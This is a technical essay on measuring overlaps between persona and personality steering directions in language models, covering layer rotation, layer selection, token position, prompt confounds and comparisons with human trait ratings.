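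Later layers can still add to the vector after the turn, even though its direction stays constant. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 3 to one of length 10 gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.96. Izawa and colleagues found that the contributions of individual parts were largely perpendicular to one another after the turn. Before the turn, neighbouring attention and MLP contributions pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

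The turn could also reflect a general boundary in the model's processing, where all activations change. To test this, Izawa and colleagues averaged the activations over responses to 1,000 general questions and made the same heatmaps. In Llama, these averages showed no sharp change at the layer where the persona directions turn. In Qwen, the averages showed a weaker version of the same structure, so the control is less conclusive there.

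The control is also weak because it compares a difference of means with a raw mean. Raw activations share a large constant part, which can keep the cosine between two layers high even if everything else changes. A closer comparison would use the difference between the means of two unrelated sets of texts, such as answers about cooking and answers about travel. If that difference also changed direction at layer 20, the change would not be specific to personas.

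The location of the turn matters because many studies of Qwen2.5-7B measure persona vectors at layer 20. A study using layer 18 and one using layer 22 would be on opposite sides of the turn. Gemma-3-12B has several sharp turns, which makes it harder to find an equivalent layer in another model.

The heatmaps compare each trait only with itself, so they don't show whether overlaps between traits also change at the turn. Those overlaps may increase, because in each model the same three attention heads (the units that make up an attention part) contributed most to all six directions. Steering individual heads among them also raised the trait scores. Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads". If these heads write a general change of style along with each trait, every direction gains a shared component at that layer. But the heads could also write six perpendicular directions, since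 the three in Qwen can together write to as many as 384 dimensions.

### Comparing directions from different layers

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* shows how hard it is to interpret cosines between layers. The paper planted four kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and built a direction for each, meant to make the model acknowledge the hint in its reasoning. It took each direction from the layer where a probe best predicted acknowledgement. It also built directions from templated answers, all at one common layer. For Gemma-3 12B, the cosines were:

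| Pair of hints | Own layers | Cosine at own layers | Cosine of templated versions at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion and metadata | 15 and 12 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor's opinion and insider tip | 15 and 41 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Metadata and insider tip | 12 and 41 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Professor's opinion and grader code | 15 and 7 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
| Metadata and grader code | 12 and 7 | −0.20 | 0.94 |
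| Insider tip and grader code | 41 and 7 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| **Mean** | | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Layer choice is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.88. The templated answers probably share wording, which would raise the overlap between the directions extracted from them. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, the metadata and grader directions came from neighbouring layers, 32 and 33, but had a cosine of only 0.05. Their templated versions had a cosine of 0.95 at layer 17. The directions are unlikely to rotate enough in one layer to explain the 0.05, so the source of the answers must matter a good deal. Taking the same directions from a common layer, with nothing else changed, would isolate the effect of layer choice.

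The paper argues that directions from different depths are comparable because the residual stream is additive. All layers do use the same coordinates, and the cosine of 0.82 between layers 15 and 41 suggests a direction can persist across 26 layers. But the same vector can have a different effect at each layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained to improve reasoning. It added each vector at the layer it was trained for and tracked the resulting change through later layers. In distant layers, that change was nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained there.

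A low cosine between directions from different layers is therefore weak evidence that two traits are separate, since rotation between layers could also produce it. A high cosine is stronger evidence that they overlap, unless both directions lie mostly along the same few coordinates with unusually large values.

### One common layer, separate layers or a sum

Using one common layer for all traits, as Feng and colleagues do with layer 20, keeps rotation between layers from affecting the measured overlap. That overlap is well defined, but it may hold only at that layer. Using each trait's own best layer may be sensible for steering, but the measurement then reflects both the overlap between traits and the rotation between layers.

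Adding up the directions from several layers is less obviously a problem, but it can change the overlap substantially. Suppose trait t has this direction at layer ℓ:

d(t, ℓ) = √0.2 s + √0.8 e(t, ℓ).

The unit vector s is the same for every trait and layer. Each trait has a different unit vector e(t, ℓ) at each layer, and these vectors are all perpendicular to s and to one another. Two traits at the same layer then have an overlap of 0.2.

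Now add up four layers for each trait. The shared parts all point the same way, so their total has a squared length of 4² × 0.2 = 3.2. The other parts are perpendicular, so only their squared lengths add up, to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The overlap between the two sums is

3.2 / (3.2 + 3.2) = 0.5.

Dividing each sum by four to get an average doesn't change the cosine. With L layers, the overlap is L/(L + 4), which is 0.71 for ten layers and 0.88 for 28. If both traits use the same positive weights w, the formula still holds with L replaced by the participation ratio of the weights, (Σw)²/Σw². For example, weights of 4, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 2, so the overlap is 0.33.

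The sum can also lower the overlap or leave it unchanged, depending on which part of the direction persists across layers:

| Part that stays the same from layer to layer | Overlap at each layer | Overlap after averaging four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both parts, or neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trait-specific part only | 0.2 | 0.06 |

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* weights layers differently for each trait and could be in any of these situations. We can't tell which from its published cosines alone, because the paper doesn't also report the overlaps at single layers.

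Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two orders of calculation on their risk-taking directions. The cosine of the averaged directions was about an eighth the size of the average of the single-layer cosines, which they attribute to rotation. Rotation alone can't explain the difference, since the table shows no change when every part is new at each layer. The trait-specific parts of the directions may have lasted longer across layers than the shared parts. Part of the difference may also come from using absolute values. A pair with an overlap of 0.3 at half the layers and −0.3 at the others has a mean absolute cosine of 0.3, but the positive and negative values can cancel when the directions are averaged first.

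*Persona Non Grata* averages the matrices of single layers, which avoids this effect but can hide a change with depth. For example, overlaps of 0.1 in one half of the layer range and 0.5 in the other average to 0.3. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* concatenates the layers, which also avoids comparisons between different layers but gives more weight to layers with longer directions. In Hollowell's model, the average activation has a length of about 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31. If trait directions grow in proportion, layer 31 counts about 35 times as much as layer 12.

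### Layers chosen for steering strength or probe accuracy

Researchers usually choose a layer for its steering strength or probe accuracy, and either criterion can bias the overlap they report. For example, the directions for two traits might each combine a shared style part with a part of their own. If the shared part has length 3 and the separate parts have length 4 at layer 12, the overlap is 9/25 = 0.36. If those lengths are reversed at layer 20, the overlap is 16/25 = 0.64. If the judge model responds more to an emphatic style than to the trait itself, steering will look stronger at layer 20, and a study that chooses its layer by steering strength will report 0.64.

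A steering test can also favour early layers for a reason unrelated to traits. Activation vectors are shorter there, so a steering vector of fixed length changes them proportionally more. Scaling the steering vector to the typical spread of activations at each layer, as Kocielnik and colleagues do, reduces this advantage.

Henry points out a different weakness in choosing a layer by probe accuracy, which may be highest where the contrasting texts differ most in surface form. Traits extracted from similar prompts can share that surface form. Henry proposed using the layer where the direction has stopped rotating. Directions from that layer did better than those from the layer of greatest separation in 341 of 493 comparisons, but better than those from other layers at a similar depth in only 263 of 493, which is close to chance. The advantage came from using later layers, so the end of rotation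 doesn't identify a correct layer either.

When probes are weak, the choice of layer may be close to random. In the experiments on chain-of-thought faithfulness, the best probes for individual hints on the hardest dataset had areas under the ROC curve of 0.61 to 0.70, measured on about 140 questions. For a useless probe, the standard error of this area would be about 0.05 on a test of that size, so the best of several dozen could come close to 0.6 by chance. The paper chose its layers on the same test questions and calls the criterion weak. If a study of traits chose layers this way, it could take the directions for two closely related traits from distant layers, and the traits could then appear unrelated.

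Choosing the layer with the cleanest separation gives more reliable directions, so noise lowers their overlap less. But if two models are each measured at their best layer, a difference in overlap between them may partly reflect how cleanly each one separates the texts. The maximum of any sweep needs similar caution, including the layer-20 peak in Geng and colleagues' correlation with human ratings. Researchers can limit the bias by choosing the layer on separate data and also reporting the overlaps at neighbouring layers.

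### What each token position contains

The last prompt token is usually the same control token in every conversation, so any difference between the trait and contrast sets at this position must come from information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. This information includes the instruction and what the model has computed about its first word. If several trait prompts make the model drop its usual polite opening, their directions will share that change, even if the answers later differ.

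The prompt mean includes every word of the prompt. The question's words are the same in both sets, so their fixed contributions cancel, but the contributions of the trait instruction's words don't. Two similarly worded instructions can therefore raise the overlap even if neither instruction affects the model's responses. Prompt length also matters, because a 20-word instruction makes up a larger part of a short prompt than of a long one.

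The response mean also reflects the words of the answer, and Hollowell's study indicates how much word choice alone can contribute. Instead of activations, Hollowell averaged static embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer runs, over the same stories. The resulting matrix of emotions had a similarity of 0.88 to the one at layer 31, about the same as that of the early-layer matrices. With static embeddings alone, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96.

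These figures show that an average over text can produce a plausible matrix before the model has processed any of the text. Computing the same baseline for traits would show how much of the overlap comes from the words in the answers. The figures don't mean that the later layers represent only vocabulary, since arousal, the difference between calm and excited emotions, correlated with human ratings at only 0.18 in the embeddings but at 0.67 in layer 31.

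Averaging also changes the balance between brief and lasting effects. Suppose one token in ten expresses the trait directly, such as an insult in an impolite answer, and shifts the activation by 10 units in a direction specific to that trait. A casual style shifts every token by 1 unit in a direction that two traits share. The overlap between the traits then depends on the tokens included:

| Tokens included | Shared shift | Trait-specific shift | Overlap |
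|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that express the trait | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Whole response | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Only the others | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A single late token could fall into the first or last row, depending on how the answer ends. A mean over the response is less erratic, but it gives more weight to anything that affects the whole answer, which usually includes style.

Token position may also affect how much a direction rotates between layers. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, eight of the nine constructions rotated quickly, and most of these came from the last prompt token. The ninth, a persona direction averaged over the model's own responses, kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers. The difference may arise because the last prompt token increasingly reflects the model's choice of next word in deeper layers, while averaging over many tokens cancels most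 of these word choices. However, the persona direction also came from different texts, so token position may not be the cause.

Frising and Balcells found that directions for the same trait align across token positions, but this doesn't establish that the overlaps between traits would agree. Testing that requires computing a separate trait-by-trait matrix for each position from the same answers. Wu and Henriksson's pipeline already extracts directions in all three ways, so the comparison would need little extra computation.

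### Reporting a full layer sweep

A full sweep should report the trait-by-trait matrix at every layer, using the same answers and token position throughout. Correlations between the matrices are useful, but the sweep should also report a measure of size, such as the mean absolute overlap or the participation ratio. A heatmap comparing each trait with itself across layers would show where the directions change. Comparisons between models should give depth as a fraction of the total, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 71% through Ministral-3-8B.

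Each matrix also needs an estimate of sampling noise. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated it by resampling the 1,200 stories for each emotion and recomputing all 171 directions. Agreement between matrices from six models ranged from 0.992 to 0.996, but the differences were still larger than those produced by resampling. For persona vectors, it would be safer to resample whole questions than single answers, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

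Studies should report the chance level for every layer and token position, since both affect how unevenly the activations vary. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a measure of this unevenness for each model as a warning about reliability. Studies should also include the embedding baseline in the sweep and treat the last few layers separately. In Gemma 2 27B, the similarity to layer 31 fell to 0.95 over the final five layers, around where activation length dropped abruptly.

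A paper that highlights one layer should state how the layer was chosen, on which data, and how much the overlap varies across nearby layers. An overlap that stays between 0.45 and 0.55 for ten layers is a much stronger result than one that is 0.5 at the chosen layer but 0.2 two layers earlier.

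## Prompt templates, topic and writing style in the contrastive data

Two unrelated traits can have an overlap of 0.5 at every layer if their contrastive data share an unintended difference. Suppose a model's extraverted answers are chattier than its introverted ones, and its open-minded answers are chattier than its conventional ones. Both difference-of-means directions then include chattiness, which increases their overlap.

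### The shared-component formula

Write each measured direction as a part specific to the trait plus a shared component:

v₁ = t₁ + βs and v₂ = t₂ + βs.

Let t₁, t₂ and s be perpendicular unit vectors, so that β is the length of the shared component relative to the trait part. The dot product of the two directions is β² and each has a squared length of 1 + β², so

overlap = β² / (1 + β²).

| β | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
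|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The overlap equals the share of each direction's squared length that lies along the shared component. A β of 0.8 is enough to produce an overlap of 0.39, the mean absolute value in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*.

If the trait parts have an overlap of c, the measured overlap is (c + β²)/(1 + β²). With c = −0.3 and β = 1, it is 0.35, so two opposed traits would look similar.

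A single shared component can't explain all of the published overlaps. If the trait parts are perpendicular but the component's size varies by trait, the overlap between traits i and j is aᵢaⱼ, where aᵢ is the cosine between trait i's direction and s. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the overlap is 0.68 between openness and extraversion, 0.33 between openness and conscientiousness, and 0.04 between extraversion and conscientiousness. These values would make a² for openness 0.68 × 0.33 / 0.04 ≈ 5.6, but it can't exceed 1. The trait parts must therefore overlap, or several shared components must affect different groups of traits.

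Research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated text, shows how large a shared component can be. *A balloon effect* (2026) measured how traits shift text such as number lists, code and DNA-like strings, and found that 77–95% of the reproducible shift was the same for every trait, depending on the format. If these are shares of squared length, the overlaps between traits would also be 0.77 to 0.95. The shared pattern grew with the number of clauses about the trait's target, from about 0.8–1.1 with one clause to 1.7–1.8 with two and 2.0 with three. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also expected directions from number sequences to overlap across traits, and found cosines near zero between different traits after removing the shared component.

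Number lists are an extreme case because they barely express the trait, so the trait part is probably small. Extra clauses could still matter for ordinary persona prompts, since longer trait descriptions might raise every overlap in a study.

### Opposite poles and neutral baselines

Whether a side effect ends up in the direction depends on the contrast set. Relative to the model's ordinary answers, suppose that a high-trait prompt shifts the activation by t + e + o and a low-trait prompt shifts it by −t + e − o. Here e stands for effects that both prompts have, such as making the model play a character, and o for effects that reverse along with the trait, such as a warm or cold tone. Then

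high − low = 2t + 2o

high − neutral = t + e + o.

Contrasting opposite poles cancels e but doesn't change the size of o relative to t. For example, suppose two unrelated traits share the same e and o, which are perpendicular to each other and to both traits' t. If t and e have length 1 and o has length 0.5, the overlap between the two traits' directions is 1.25/2.25 ≈ 0.56 with a neutral baseline and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 with opposite poles.

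A neutral baseline can even distort the relation between the two ends of one trait. If e is as long as t and o is zero, the directions for the high and low ends are t + e and −t + e. Their cosine is 0, although it should be −1 because the two ends are opposites.

| Source of confounding | Opposite poles | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction | Cancels if both poles use similar roles | Remains |
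| Answer format | Cancels if both sides use the same formats and labels equally often | Remains if the assistant's usual format differs |
| Topic | Cancels if both sides answer the same questions | Cancels under the same condition |
| Response length | Remains if one pole writes more | Remains if the persona writes more or less than the assistant |
| Emotional tone | Usually remains | Usually remains |
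| Refusals on one side only | Remain | Remain |

For some traits, the two designs are nearly the same, because the opposite of evil or impolite is roughly how a chat model already behaves. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct*, an article on the standard pipeline, gives the example pair "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". A direction extracted from such a pair includes anything that changes when the model leaves its default assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that the average difference between the default assistant and role-played characters aligns with the main axis of variation among personas, so this shared component could be large. It should cancel better for a trait like extraversion, where neither pole is the default.

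Emotional tone is harder to cancel because it often reverses with the trait. For low empathy, *Neural Transparency* has the model respond with detachment and focus only on facts. The high- and low-empathy responses therefore also differ in tone (warm or cold) and subject (feelings or facts). Another trait whose low pole is similarly matter-of-fact would share both differences.

Topic cancels out only if the positive and negative responses answer the same questions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which they don't. For formality, it contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went. For politeness, it contrasts a diplomatic response to a colleague with a blunt reply to "someone who criticized you". Both positive prompts are set at work, while the negative ones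 involve a friend or an unspecified person. The workplace setting, as well as any real connection between formality and politeness, could therefore make the two directions overlap.

Response length affects an average over tokens because some effects occur only at the start of an answer. Suppose the first 20 tokens of every answer have an activation of 10 along some "opening" direction and the rest have an activation of zero. The average along that direction is 4 for a 50-token answer and 1 for a 200-token answer. The directions for any two traits that shorten answers from 200 to 50 tokens would therefore share a component of size 3, even if all the answers open the same way.

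Refusals are a particular problem for harmful traits, as both Zeng and colleagues and Geng and colleagues found. Suppose a fifth of the answers in the harmful set are refusals, which shift the activation by 4 units in the same direction for every trait. The other four fifths express the trait and shift the activation by 1 unit in a direction specific to that trait. Averaged over the whole set, the refusal shift and the trait shift are both 0.8 units, so two unrelated harmful traits would have a measured overlap of 0.5.

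Filtering out the refusals can create a different confound. If the model refuses mainly the most provocative questions, the remaining harmful answers come from milder questions than those in the contrast set, and the difference of means includes this difference in topic. Keeping only questions with usable answers in both sets would avoid this, but the dataset would be smaller and milder.

### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

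Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the prompt format changes a direction when the questions stay the same. They extracted directions by difference of means at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets. Only some of these datasets concern the assistant's personality, while others cover political and ethical attitudes or potentially dangerous behaviours.

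Their prompts combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in after the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples of questions with answers. This gave seven prompt types. Directions for the same behaviour had these cosines across prompt types:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both with a filled-in answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both with a filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
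| Neither with a filled-in answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All pairs | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The lowest value, 0.07, must come from comparing a prompt type that has a filled-in answer with one that doesn't. Token position explains part of that difference. Braun and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer itself when it was filled in, and otherwise at the last prompt token, before the model has produced an answer. But position can't explain the values of 0.32 to 0.44, because all of those directions come from the last prompt token. Sampling noise can't explain them either, because with 200 to 500 training questions, repeated samples of the same prompt type gave directions with cosines above 0.99.

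These cosines compare directions for the same behaviour, but the shared-component model shows how they could relate to overlaps between traits. Suppose two prompt types produce the directions t + βs and t + βs′, where s and s′ are perpendicular. The cosine between them is 1/(1 + β²), so a cosine of 0.4 implies a β of 1.22. The first prompt type would then give unrelated traits an overlap of 0.6 if s is the same for every trait, but would add no overlap if s differs from trait to trait. Measuring overlaps between different behaviours within each prompt type would show which case is closer to the truth.

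Directions for different traits may overlap partly because their prompts share a template. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how many question pairs each prompt type needs to closely reproduce the direction from the full data. When the prompts had an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for most datasets to reach a cosine above 0.95 with that direction. Most datasets needed about 150 pairs when the prompts had only a filled-in answer. The instruction is identical in every prompt for a behaviour, so it probably adds nearly the same vector to every pair. A direction can therefore agree closely across samples and still represent just the instruction rather than the trait, and instructions for different traits often follow the same template.

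Steering tests don't reveal these differences in direction. On average, all seven prompt types shifted the model's answers toward the intended behaviour, and none was clearly best. For many pairs of prompt types, steering strength correlated above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. So two directions can be equally effective on average while affecting different questions.

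This limits what we can conclude from a robustness test by Feng and colleagues. They had several language models write the contrastive prompts for their personality directions, and the resulting directions steered Llama-3-8B about equally well. But directions extracted from different models' prompts could still point different ways, and the overlap between traits could differ too.

Rewording an instruction is also a weak test of whether an overlap depends on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements under five prompt templates. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had high cosines with one another, but mostly low cosines with probes trained without an instruction. The study tested truth rather than personality, but if traits behave similarly, an overlap between them could persist under every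 rewording and still depend on the presence of an instruction.

### Planted topics and answer labels

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound into their data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

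The basic direction for a concept was its mean activation minus the average of the means for all concepts. In the skewed data, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. If the directions for two concepts both had this cosine with the same topic direction, their overlap would be at least 2 × 0.849² − 1 = 0.44. It would be 0.72 if the parts not along the topic were perpendicular to each other.

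The skew also made steering worse. The basic direction's score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the known topic direction, the score was 0.583, so the topic seems to account for the whole decline.

They also tested a correction that doesn't use topic labels. It keeps the directions along which a concept's activations vary more than other concepts' activations do, and projects the basic direction onto them. This lowered the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. But the projection also reduces anything that several concepts share, including any real connection between them. Low overlap between the corrected directions would therefore be weak evidence that the original concepts are separate.

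The planted-topic test shows the mechanism but doesn't involve personality. Xenos and colleagues applied the correction to the Big Five using BIG5-CHAT, the dataset behind *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. The correction scored 5 to 9 points higher than difference of means on a 100-point scale in three models. This suggests that difference of means picks up something unhelpful from that dataset, though not necessarily topic.

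Answer labels can have an even stronger effect. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", even for obvious contradictions. To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos took contradiction examples and subtracted the mean activation for failures from the mean for successes. All the successes ended in the word "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", so the difference between the means also contained the label.

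Steering with this direction appeared to fix the problem, but it also made the model call valid inferences contradictions. On problems it had previously solved 99.6% of the time, its accuracy fell to 40.4%. A direction from PCA lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 44.2%. Adding the difference-of-means direction only at the final label had the full effect on contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none.

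These results strongly suggest that the direction mostly represents the answer label. Yuan and Vlachos infer this from the model's behaviour and leave measuring the cosine between the direction and the label direction to future work. Only their success set used prompts with worked examples, so the direction may also include that difference.

Their task was logical, but a personality questionnaire could have the same flaw. Suppose that the high-trait answer is "agree" for a proportion p of the items and "disagree" for the rest. If the two labels are L units apart, the direction contains a label component of length (2p − 1)L. With L = 2 and a trait part of length 1, the overlap between two unrelated traits would be:

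| Items where "agree" is the high-trait answer | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Reversing the wording of half the items removes this component. Contrasting opposite poles does not, since each pole still goes with its own label.

### Extraction under another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, found that a persona in the system prompt affects a trait direction even when it is the same on both sides of the contrast. Under the simple additive model, the subtraction would remove the persona's effect. The paper compared directions for personality traits such as assertiveness, extracted from the default assistant, with those extracted while the model played other personas. The directions differed materially, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also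 corresponded to differences in steering and in how well probes worked.

This is direct evidence about personality traits, and it implies that a trait and a persona interact. An assertive nurse and an assertive drill sergeant may express the trait so differently that subtracting the unassertive version of each gives two different directions. The cancellations in the table above are therefore approximate. If a persona moves several trait directions the same way, it will also change the overlaps between them, but we can't tell by how much without a trait-by-trait matrix for each persona.

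Personas that differ between the poles have a more direct effect. Geng and colleagues use prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning", with five characters at each pole of a trait. Baelish is also ambitious, calculating and a nobleman, and the characters at the other pole may be none of these. The contrast between poles doesn't cancel such differences, although averaging over five characters reduces those that aren't typical of the pole.

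Different traits also share characters. Geng and colleagues fill 3,850 character slots across 385 traits with only 877 different characters, so each character appears about four times on average. Traits that share characters may overlap partly because of those characters' voices and settings.

The choice of characters could also increase the match between the model's trait-by-trait matrix and the human one. Geng and colleagues chose the characters with the most extreme human ratings on each trait. If people rate cunning characters as cruel, the prompts for "cunning" will tend to include cruel characters, which brings the human association into the model's "cunning" direction. The choice of characters can't be the only reason for the match, because a weaker but still substantial match remained when they left out the names.

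### Whether style belongs to the trait

One objection to treating writing style as contamination is that style is part of personality. Extraverts write differently from introverts, and Geng and colleagues cite earlier research in which linguistic features predicted people's Big Five scores. Removing every difference in style could therefore remove part of the trait.

Geng and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. They compared the model's trait directions with its activations on quotations from 256 fictional characters who hadn't appeared in the extraction prompts. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings over all 385 traits, and 0.40 over the 195 traits on which the model and people agreed best. The quotations contained almost no explicit trait words, so the directions must respond to how the characters speak, what they talk about, or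 both.

Relying on speech gives wrong results for some characters. About 7% had a negative correlation, usually because their way of talking didn't match their personality. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold and self-interested, but people rated him as a warm companion. A direction that represented only disposition would avoid this error, but it might need more than a few lines of dialogue to work.

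Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gordon Allport for a possible way to separate a trait from a writing style. Allport held that a trait can produce responses that differ in words, tone and action but serve the same function. Agreeableness, for example, might appear as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. A soothing tone that appears only in the first situation therefore isn't essential to agreeableness by this standard. But a style that appears in every situation, as an extravert's talkativeness might, could still be part of the trait.

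The cosine between two trait directions can't show whether the style they share belongs to the traits or came from the prompts. Suppose both directions contain the same style component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 4, with all three components perpendicular. The measured directions are the same in either case, and their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. If the style belongs to both traits, this is the correct overlap, and removing the style would wrongly lower it to 0. If the style came from the prompts, the correct overlap is 0.

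Which overlap value to report depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether steering toward extraversion will also make answers seem more agreeable should use the value that includes style, because steering will change the style and readers will notice. Claiming that the model represents the two traits as related requires stronger evidence, since a chatty style alone could produce the overlap.

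### Matched situations

Matched designs hold the situation fixed so that fewer irrelevant differences enter the contrast. In Zhang and colleagues' sentence pairs, for example, the same opening clause leads to a high-trait reaction in one sentence and a low-trait reaction in the other. The situations come from a psychological inventory, and the pairs are spread evenly over six narrower facets of each trait. This design keeps the topic the same on both sides and stops any one situation from dominating the direction.

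To check whether their sparse-autoencoder features depended on particular words, they rewrote the sentences with different vocabulary and syntax. They then counted how many more sentences activated each feature at one end of the trait than at the other:

| Trait | Original difference | Difference after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
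| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

All five features stayed above Zhang and colleagues' selection threshold of 80. However, the difference fell by 45% for neuroticism and 28% for openness, so those two features probably depend partly on wording. The test covers single features, so it doesn't show whether overlaps between traits would change. Repeating the test with differences of means would require only a second trait-by-trait matrix from the rewritten sentences.

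Matching length, topic and syntax doesn't seem to make the overlaps small. The matched pairs in *Persona Non Grata* still gave mean absolute overlaps of 0.24 to 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the less closely matched texts in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. The studies differ in other ways, but this is some evidence that length and topic aren't the main source of overlap between the Big Five. Emotional tone could be the main source, because a calm reaction and an anxious one differ in tone even when they describe the same situation at the same length.

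A stronger design would use equal numbers of chatty and terse texts at each pole, so that the average effect of style cancels and the effect of the trait remains. For example, "Party at mine. Bring everyone." is terse but extraverted, and a long, rambling message about wanting to stay home is chatty but introverted. Researchers could also compute the overlap within each style separately. If extraversion and openness still overlapped at 0.4 in both, chattiness would be an unlikely explanation.

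## Checks that separate trait structure from measurement artefact

A trait-by-trait matrix can look orderly because the traits are related within the model, or because of the prompts and characters used to extract them. Geng and colleagues ran an unusually large number of checks to distinguish these explanations. Their matrix of 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct has a Mantel correlation of 0.765 with one built from human ratings. Some of the checks rule out an artefact, but others would probably have given the same result with or without one.

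### Human ratings and near-synonyms

The human ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers place fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. After dropping careless raters, Geng and colleagues had 77 million ratings from 3.4 million quiz sessions, with a median of 26 ratings for each pairing of character and trait. They split the sessions at random into two halves and built a matrix from each. The two correlated at 0.998, so noise in the human ratings hardly affects the result.

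Near-synonyms are a more serious concern, because a model that only captures which trait words mean the same thing would get those pairs right and raise the correlation. Geng and colleagues therefore linked any two traits whose human correlation had an absolute value of at least 0.8, grouped traits connected by a chain of links, and dropped every pair within a group. The Mantel correlation over the remaining 58,623 pairs was 0.708.

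This control removes much more than synonyms. It drops 15,297 pairs, which is possible only if at least one group has 81 or more traits, and most of those can't be synonyms of one another. Dropping the strongest human correlations also narrows the range of values, which tends to lower any correlation. Synonyms therefore probably account for only part of the fall from 0.765 to 0.708.

### Prompts, answers and layers

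The main prompts name a trait and a character chosen from the human ratings, who could carry human associations into the model's directions. Geng and colleagues tested this by repeating the extraction with only the trait or only the character, and compared the three methods on the 220 traits for which all of them worked:

| Prompt | Traits with enough usable answers (out of 402) | Mantel correlation on the 220 shared traits |
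|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0.775 |

The choice of characters can't explain the trait-only correlation of 0.635. It might explain the additional 0.14, but that increase could also come from clearer answers, because models express a trait more readily when they play someone. Characters alone give a better match than the trait's own name, which is suspicious, although the trait still enters the character-only method through the scenarios and the judge model, both of which use its two poles.

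To test whether the overlap comes from the choice of characters, it would be better to use characters who break the usual pattern, such as cunning characters whom people rate as kind. If the "cunning" direction still overlapped with "cruel" to the same extent, the association would have to come from something other than the characters. Choosing the characters from one half of the raters would not answer this question, because the trait associations are nearly identical in both halves.

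The table also doesn't show how well the three model matrices agree with one another, though correlating them directly would take one line of code. Two matrices that correlate with a third at 0.635 and 0.775 could correlate with each other at anything from 0.00 to 0.98.

The match with human ratings peaks at layer 20 under all three methods and is significant at every layer tested. Each overlap matrix uses directions from a single layer, so rotation between layers can't affect it. Because all three methods share this peak, it is unlikely to be a chance result of one set of prompts, although the methods use the same model and scenarios. The shared peak doesn't show whether the overlaps are larger or smaller at other layers.

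Geng and colleagues also varied which answers they kept, requiring stricter judge scores or keeping only the 10 to 30 most extreme answers per pole. On the 112 traits with enough answers for every version, the Mantel correlation stayed between 0.832 and 0.865, and each new matrix correlated at 0.958 or more with the original. Every version used only answers that had passed the first filter, so an error in that filter would affect them all. The original selection gives a Mantel correlation of 0.864 on these 112 traits but 0.765 on the full set, so Mantel correlations from different trait sets are not comparable.

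### A mean overlap of 0.003 and a typical overlap of 0.44

The mean cosine over all pairs is 0.003, but the participation ratio of 5.16 implies much larger individual overlaps. For n directions of length 1, the ratio is n² divided by the sum of all the squared cosines, so

mean squared cosine = 1/PR.

This gives a mean squared cosine of 0.194 and a typical overlap of √0.194 = 0.44. The mean includes each trait's cosine with itself, but with 385 traits, leaving those out makes almost no difference.

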